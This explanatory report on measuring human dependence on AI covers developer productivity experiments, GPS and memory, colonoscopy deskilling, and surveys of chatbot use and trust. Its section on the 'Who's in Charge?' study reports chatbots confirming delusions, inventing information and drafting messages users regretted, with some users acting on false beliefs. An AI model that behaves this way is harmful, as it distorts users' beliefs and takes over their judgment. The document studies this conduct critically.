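An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and four and a half with it. She also has two that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI would cut her total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If she holds back the two long tasks, the experiment covers only the other eight, where AI saves 10%.

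METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to do tedious work. But based on interviews and surveys with developers, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they were told to do without AI, and one finished none of those. Others used several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

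None of this shows that the developers had lost any skill. They had a median of ten years' experience, and the one who avoided the twenty-hour tasks expected to be able to finish them. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone in that position can still walk, but his dependence, measured in hours, has grown because the Uber is so much faster. D in the earlier table grows for the same reason when a better assistant arrives.

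METR's experience suggests that dependence on AI will become harder to measure as it grows. To measure it, researchers need people to work without AI, and those who would struggle most have the most reason to refuse. METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and choosing the tasks itself. Choosing the tasks would stop developers from holding back those they dread doing without AI, but developers could still decline to take part.

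### Drivers and satellite navigation

People have used satellite navigation long enough for researchers to check whether they have lost skills. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and asked how many hours they had used GPS in their lives.

In one test, drivers learned which paths in a virtual maze led to hidden objects. They saw two neighbouring paths at a time, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids behind them. The researchers then paired each path with its neighbour on the other side. Someone who had memorised "go left when I see the pyramids" could now go wrong, while someone who had learned where the object was relative to the pyramids could still find it. Following a GPS is more like memorising the turn, because the driver turns when told to and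 doesn't need to know where anything is.

Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse in the first round after the switch. They also drew less accurate maps of a second maze and noticed fewer landmarks in it. The correlations were between −0.22 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between drivers. Five of the 11 navigation measures had a statistically significant relationship with lifetime GPS use.

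About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more in the second round after the switch (a correlation of −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). Three of the 11 measures were now significantly related to hours of use. With so few people, the estimates are very imprecise, and the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10.

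People with a poor or worsening sense of direction might use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because drivers who used GPS more didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these self-ratings were a poor guide to ability. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but did slightly worse after the switch. Among the 13 drivers who returned, the plausible range for the correlation between GPS use and a change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost anything.

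*How is GPS used?* (2024) lists several other studies with similar results, in which people who depended more on GPS had a poorer sense of direction, felt more anxious about finding their way or were worse at learning the layout of new places. They may have become worse because they stopped practising, or they may have depended on GPS because they were already worse. The 13 returning drivers were tested twice, so their results are some evidence for lost practice, but 13 people are too few to settle the question.

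### Doctors who examine patients with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI.

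That is six fewer patients in every hundred. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills to AI. But the rate could have fallen even if the doctors were as good as before, because the patients they examined without AI in the later period may have been healthier. Detection rates can also vary with the season or drift for other reasons. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for those they hadn't.

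A newer Norwegian trial found no decline among 13 doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
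| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection rate after AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Use of AI during the later period | On other patients | None |

The last row may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between patients with AI and patients without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Doctors used to the marks on the screen might look less carefully on days without them, and so miss adenomas they still know how to find.

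But the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it seems, because AI didn't help the experienced doctors even while they were using it. They detected polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and the experienced ones may have largely ignored the AI, in which case they had no reason to lose skill because of it.

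The less experienced doctors did rely on it. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the rates in the first and last periods were about the same. But these doctors were still learning, and their last period came on average about 17 months after their first, so the experience they gained could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, too few to say much about any of those three.

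Two other studies offer some evidence against deskilling. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over the three years after a Japanese group introduced AI, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. With only six doctors, the difference could easily have arisen for reasons unrelated to AI.

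Together, these studies make a rapid and lasting loss of colonoscopy skill look less likely than it did from the Polish figures alone. They are also a reason for caution about Park and colleagues' estimate that such skills fade within weeks.

### Conversations in which people hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?* looks at what people let a chatbot decide for them. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

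One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the council, and the comment might express a view she doesn't hold.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm.

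| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

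They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability such as a crisis or isolation.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

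Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one in 300. The researchers calculate that if the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

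Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to those in which people ask for personal advice.

Some users asked for every word of their romantic messages, and the AI supplied the text, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Personal relationships were the most common subject when people handed actions over to AI. Romantic messages are simple enough to write alone, so these users seem to have wanted confidence or better results. This supports the earlier suspicion that if people come to deal with each other through AI, it will be for reasons other than the complexity of the world.

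The most dependent users asked the AI what to do before almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, about a quarter involved people whose other support had collapsed. In most of the rest, people had some support, but with gaps that the AI filled. These people said they couldn't manage without it, but nobody tested whether that was true.

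The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. Some made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

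### More of these conversations, and better ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so *Who's in Charge?* studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

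People talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Signs of vulnerability also became more common. People may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or the mix of people who left ratings may have changed.

A better model could change who leaves ratings. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one conversation in a month. Of these, 400 are complaining about broken code, and 50, or 5%, are handing over personal decisions in the conversation they rate. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, those 50 people make up about 7% of the remaining 700, although no more people are handing over decisions.

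The rise began around the time that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the researchers doubt that the release alone explains it. They also couldn't track individual users across conversations. The trend could come from the same people handing over more, from different people using Claude or leaving ratings, or from Claude behaving differently. Unlike Chatterji and colleagues' data on groups of users, the trend can't show growth in reliance per person.

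Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of harm. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. Users who had acted against their values often expressed regret, so they knew that something had gone wrong, while most of those with false beliefs apparently didn't. Companies can therefore use ratings to detect advice that users regret, but not falsehoods that users still believe.

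Ratings matter because companies can use them to train chatbots. One way is to build a "preference model", a program that predicts which of several replies people would choose, and train the chatbot to score well with it. The researchers tested one with 360 invented prompts designed to elicit replies in which Claude took over a user's judgment. For each prompt, Claude wrote 32 replies and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. This made replies that took over the user's judgment neither much more nor much less common. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may be why it didn't favour these replies as users appeared to.

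The researchers acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. A thumbs up at the end of a conversation doesn't show whether the user will be glad of the advice a year later or wish she had ignored it. Asking the same users again months later would be a better test, and would also show how many had gone back to deciding for themselves.

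## What users and experts say in surveys

Surveys can include people who avoid chatbots, who don't appear in chat logs. Researchers can also ask users what they think of AI, which the logs don't record, including whether they trust its answers and whether they expect to need human help in future.

### How many people use AI, and for what

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. In 2024 the figure was 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and the question was whether they had ever used one, with three examples named, including ChatGPT. The new wording probably doesn't explain a 16-point rise, though. Daily use was much less common, at 27% of men and 20% of women.

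Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) shows that chatbot use fell with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. If people keep their habits as they get older, overall use will rise for decades as younger generations replace older ones.

Among the 51% of adults who didn't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason and 45% gave distrust of the answers. Two-thirds of these non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, and 21% said they were at least somewhat likely to. If everyone in that 21% started and nobody else did, about 60% of adults would use chatbots.

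But people can start using AI without choosing a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that Pew also found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results. Even if every chatbot user also reads the summaries, at least 11% of adults read them but don't use chatbots, or about one in five of those who don't use chatbots.

People mostly used chatbots to learn things. In Pew's survey, 45% of men and 39% of women used them to search for information, and about a fifth of each group used them for medical advice. Only 4% of people used them for companionship, and 6% thought chatbots helped their relationships.

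### AI as a source of news

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

Only 1% called AI their main source of news, far below half. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring whether people use AI as their main channel. Ten times as many people get news from chatbots every week, so figures for use can overstate how many people rely mainly on AI.

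People's reasons for using chatbots for news are relevant to whether convenience or complexity comes first. Of those users, 42% wanted more depth or explanation, 39% found chatbots faster than other ways of getting news, and 36% used them to summarise complicated stories. People could choose several reasons, so both motives already seem to matter, though the stories they wanted help with were about a world that people still mostly run.

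A third of these users, or only about 3% of everyone surveyed, asked chatbots to judge whether a news source was reliable. This kind of reliance is important because people who let a chatbot decide which news sources to trust can't easily use those sources to check its answers.

### Developers use AI alongside other sources

Software developers have moved much further toward using AI. In the 2026 edition of an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, 83% searched online when they needed an answer and 70% asked an AI agent, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026). In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 1% used only AI.

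These figures don't show which source developers use more. A developer who takes 95 questions a month to AI and five to a search engine would tick both boxes, as would one who does the reverse. The 2025 survey included a more direct question, about which tasks people did mostly with AI. About 6,000 developers said they searched for answers mostly with AI. They made up 12% of all participants, many of whom skipped the question.

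### Use can rise while trust falls

Stack Overflow's surveys also show that people can use AI more while trusting it less. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures for use up to 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) compares trust in 2024 and 2025, and Tech Brew (2025) compares distrust in the same years. For 2026, TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17% used no AI tools, so 83% used them.

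| Share of developers who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | – |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | – |
| Feel favourable about using them | over 70% | over 70% | 60% | 62% |

Stack Overflow surveyed 49,009 people from 29 May to 23 June 2025, according to ADTmag (2026). It asked how much developers trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In its next survey, which ran from June to August 2026 and had 30,903 participants, it asked how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" and offered answers that described when they trusted it.

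Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) makes a faulty comparison when it reports a huge increase in the share with some trust in AI, from 31% to 87% in a year. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) gives the earlier figure as 33%, and the new answers count almost any use as trust. The running total in this table shows how much the share depends on which answers are counted as trust.

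| Answer in 2026 | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% | 7% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% | 23% |
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% | 71% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% | 87% |

A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, so these surveys don't show whether trust rose or fell in 2026. TechRadar saw growing distrust in the same results that Stack Overflow saw as a surge of trust.

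The question about use also changed in 2026, and the participants were never a random sample. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026, 64% of participants visited the site less for simple questions. If the developers who trust AI most have stopped visiting, those who still answer the survey will be more sceptical than developers in general, which may explain some of the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025.

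If the fall in trust was real, it weakens the argument that people are unlikely to rely on AI because they don't trust it. Use rose by 17 percentage points in the same year that trust fell by ten. But this doesn't show that developers had become dependent on AI, because a tool that is right seven times in ten is worth using if checking takes a minute and doing the work takes an hour. The developers who trust AI when they can verify its work also still need the skill to do so.

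A developer might also use AI she distrusts because her employer has doubled her targets and she can't meet them without it. She would give the same answers about use and trust as a colleague who could stop using AI tomorrow. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask both developers how losing AI would affect their work, and either might guess wrong.

### Why news readers look different

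The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Use was also higher in countries where people trusted chatbots more. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use, and one survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

This is consistent with the developer figures, because the Reuters Institute compared users with non-users at one time, while Stack Overflow compared one year with the next. Average trust can fall while users still trust AI more than non-users do.

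The link between trust and use was weaker for social media than for chatbots. The Reuters Institute suggests that people choose to ask a chatbot for news but often come across news on social media while doing something else, so they may keep getting it there even if they don't trust it. If AI becomes hard to avoid, the link between trust and AI use should weaken too, and the Reuters Institute could check for this in later surveys.

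Worry about AI hasn't stopped people from using it either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026. Of these, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30, the group most likely to use chatbots, the figure was 55%. People can be concerned about AI without distrusting it, since someone can find a chatbot accurate and still fear that it will take her job.

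### Confidence and critical thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) for examples of using AI at work, and collected 936. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task.

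One would expect this if people check AI mainly when they trust it less or know enough to judge it. But it doesn't show that anyone became worse at thinking. Suppose two accountants used to spend 20 minutes checking a forecast and now spend five. One has learned that the software rarely gets this kind of forecast wrong. The other no longer knows what to look for. Both would report less effort, but only the second has lost an ability, and she may not know it. Lee and colleagues would have needed to test the workers more than once without AI to find such a loss.

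In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% of developers chose "I've become less confident in my own problem-solving" from a list of problems with AI tools. They may have lost skill, or just compared themselves with a faster machine. Some of the other 80% may have lost skill without noticing, since the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot didn't think they had. On the same list, 66% complained of answers that were almost right, while only 16% found it hard to understand how or why the code worked.

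The survey also asked developers when they would still want a person's help if AI could do most coding tasks. Three-quarters would want it when they didn't trust the AI's answer, and 61% when they wanted to understand something fully. Only 4% thought they wouldn't need people any more. These developers expect to be able to check AI's answers with human experts, which requires some people to keep their coding skills.

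### What experts expect

Elon University in North Carolina has twice asked technology experts about life with more advanced AI. For the first canvass, it invited more than 2,000 experts, and 301 answered at least one question between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports that 61% expected deep or dramatic change in human capacities and behaviour by 2035. Half expected mostly negative change in people's capacity and willingness to think deeply, and 21% expected mostly positive change. More experts expected gains than losses in curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

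Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, expected people to think less because most of them find mental effort unpleasant and AI lets them avoid it. By his explanation, this could happen even if the world became no harder to understand.

The second canvass dealt more directly with AI's place in people's lives. Between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, 386 of more than 4,000 invited experts took part. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years. Once AI has become significantly more advanced, 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

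The 56% may not all agree with the conditional claim, because "influence" is too broad. An AI that sets the price of bread influences everyone who buys a loaf, so an expert who expects only that could be among the 56%. The question also doesn't cover whether people could manage without AI.

Neither group was a random sample, as Anderson and Rainie state in both reports. Elon University chose whom to invite, and at least 85% of those invited to the first canvass and 90% of those invited to the second didn't take part. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The percentages therefore describe these respondents, not experts in general. They also don't show a trend, because the two canvasses asked different questions.

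In the second canvass, Roger Spitz feared "humans becoming dangerously reliant on systems they do not understand" and questioned whether people would stay involved in decisions. Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy, instead predicted humanity's "finest moment", saying that people have remarkable abilities to cope with new challenges.

Thierer could accept that people will rely heavily on AI and still reject Spitz's fear. His confidence rests on how people adapted to earlier technologies. That record is encouraging, but some people still understood those earlier machines, and Spitz worries about a future in which no one understands the machines.

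### Reliance that people don't notice or can't foresee

People can report using AI only if they know they are using it. The Next Web (2026) reports that many people in Pew's survey used products with AI features, such as smartwatches and smart speakers, without identifying them as AI. Someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a search page may tell an interviewer that she never uses AI. Surveys will underestimate reliance on AI more as it blends further into ordinary products.

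People may also misremember what they do. Across 27 markets, 9% of the Reuters Institute's respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, which would be nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a link inside an AI summary after 1% of the searches that produced a summary. One figure covers chatbots and the other covers search summaries, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, but the Reuters Institute warns that people may give the answer that sounds responsible.

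Questions about the future are even harder to answer, because nobody has lived in a world full of AIs. A retired man who tells Pew he won't use a chatbot next year probably assumes that his bank will still answer the phone and that he will still understand his doctor's letters. He may be right about next year, but he will have to decide again if the bank closes its phone line in 2035.
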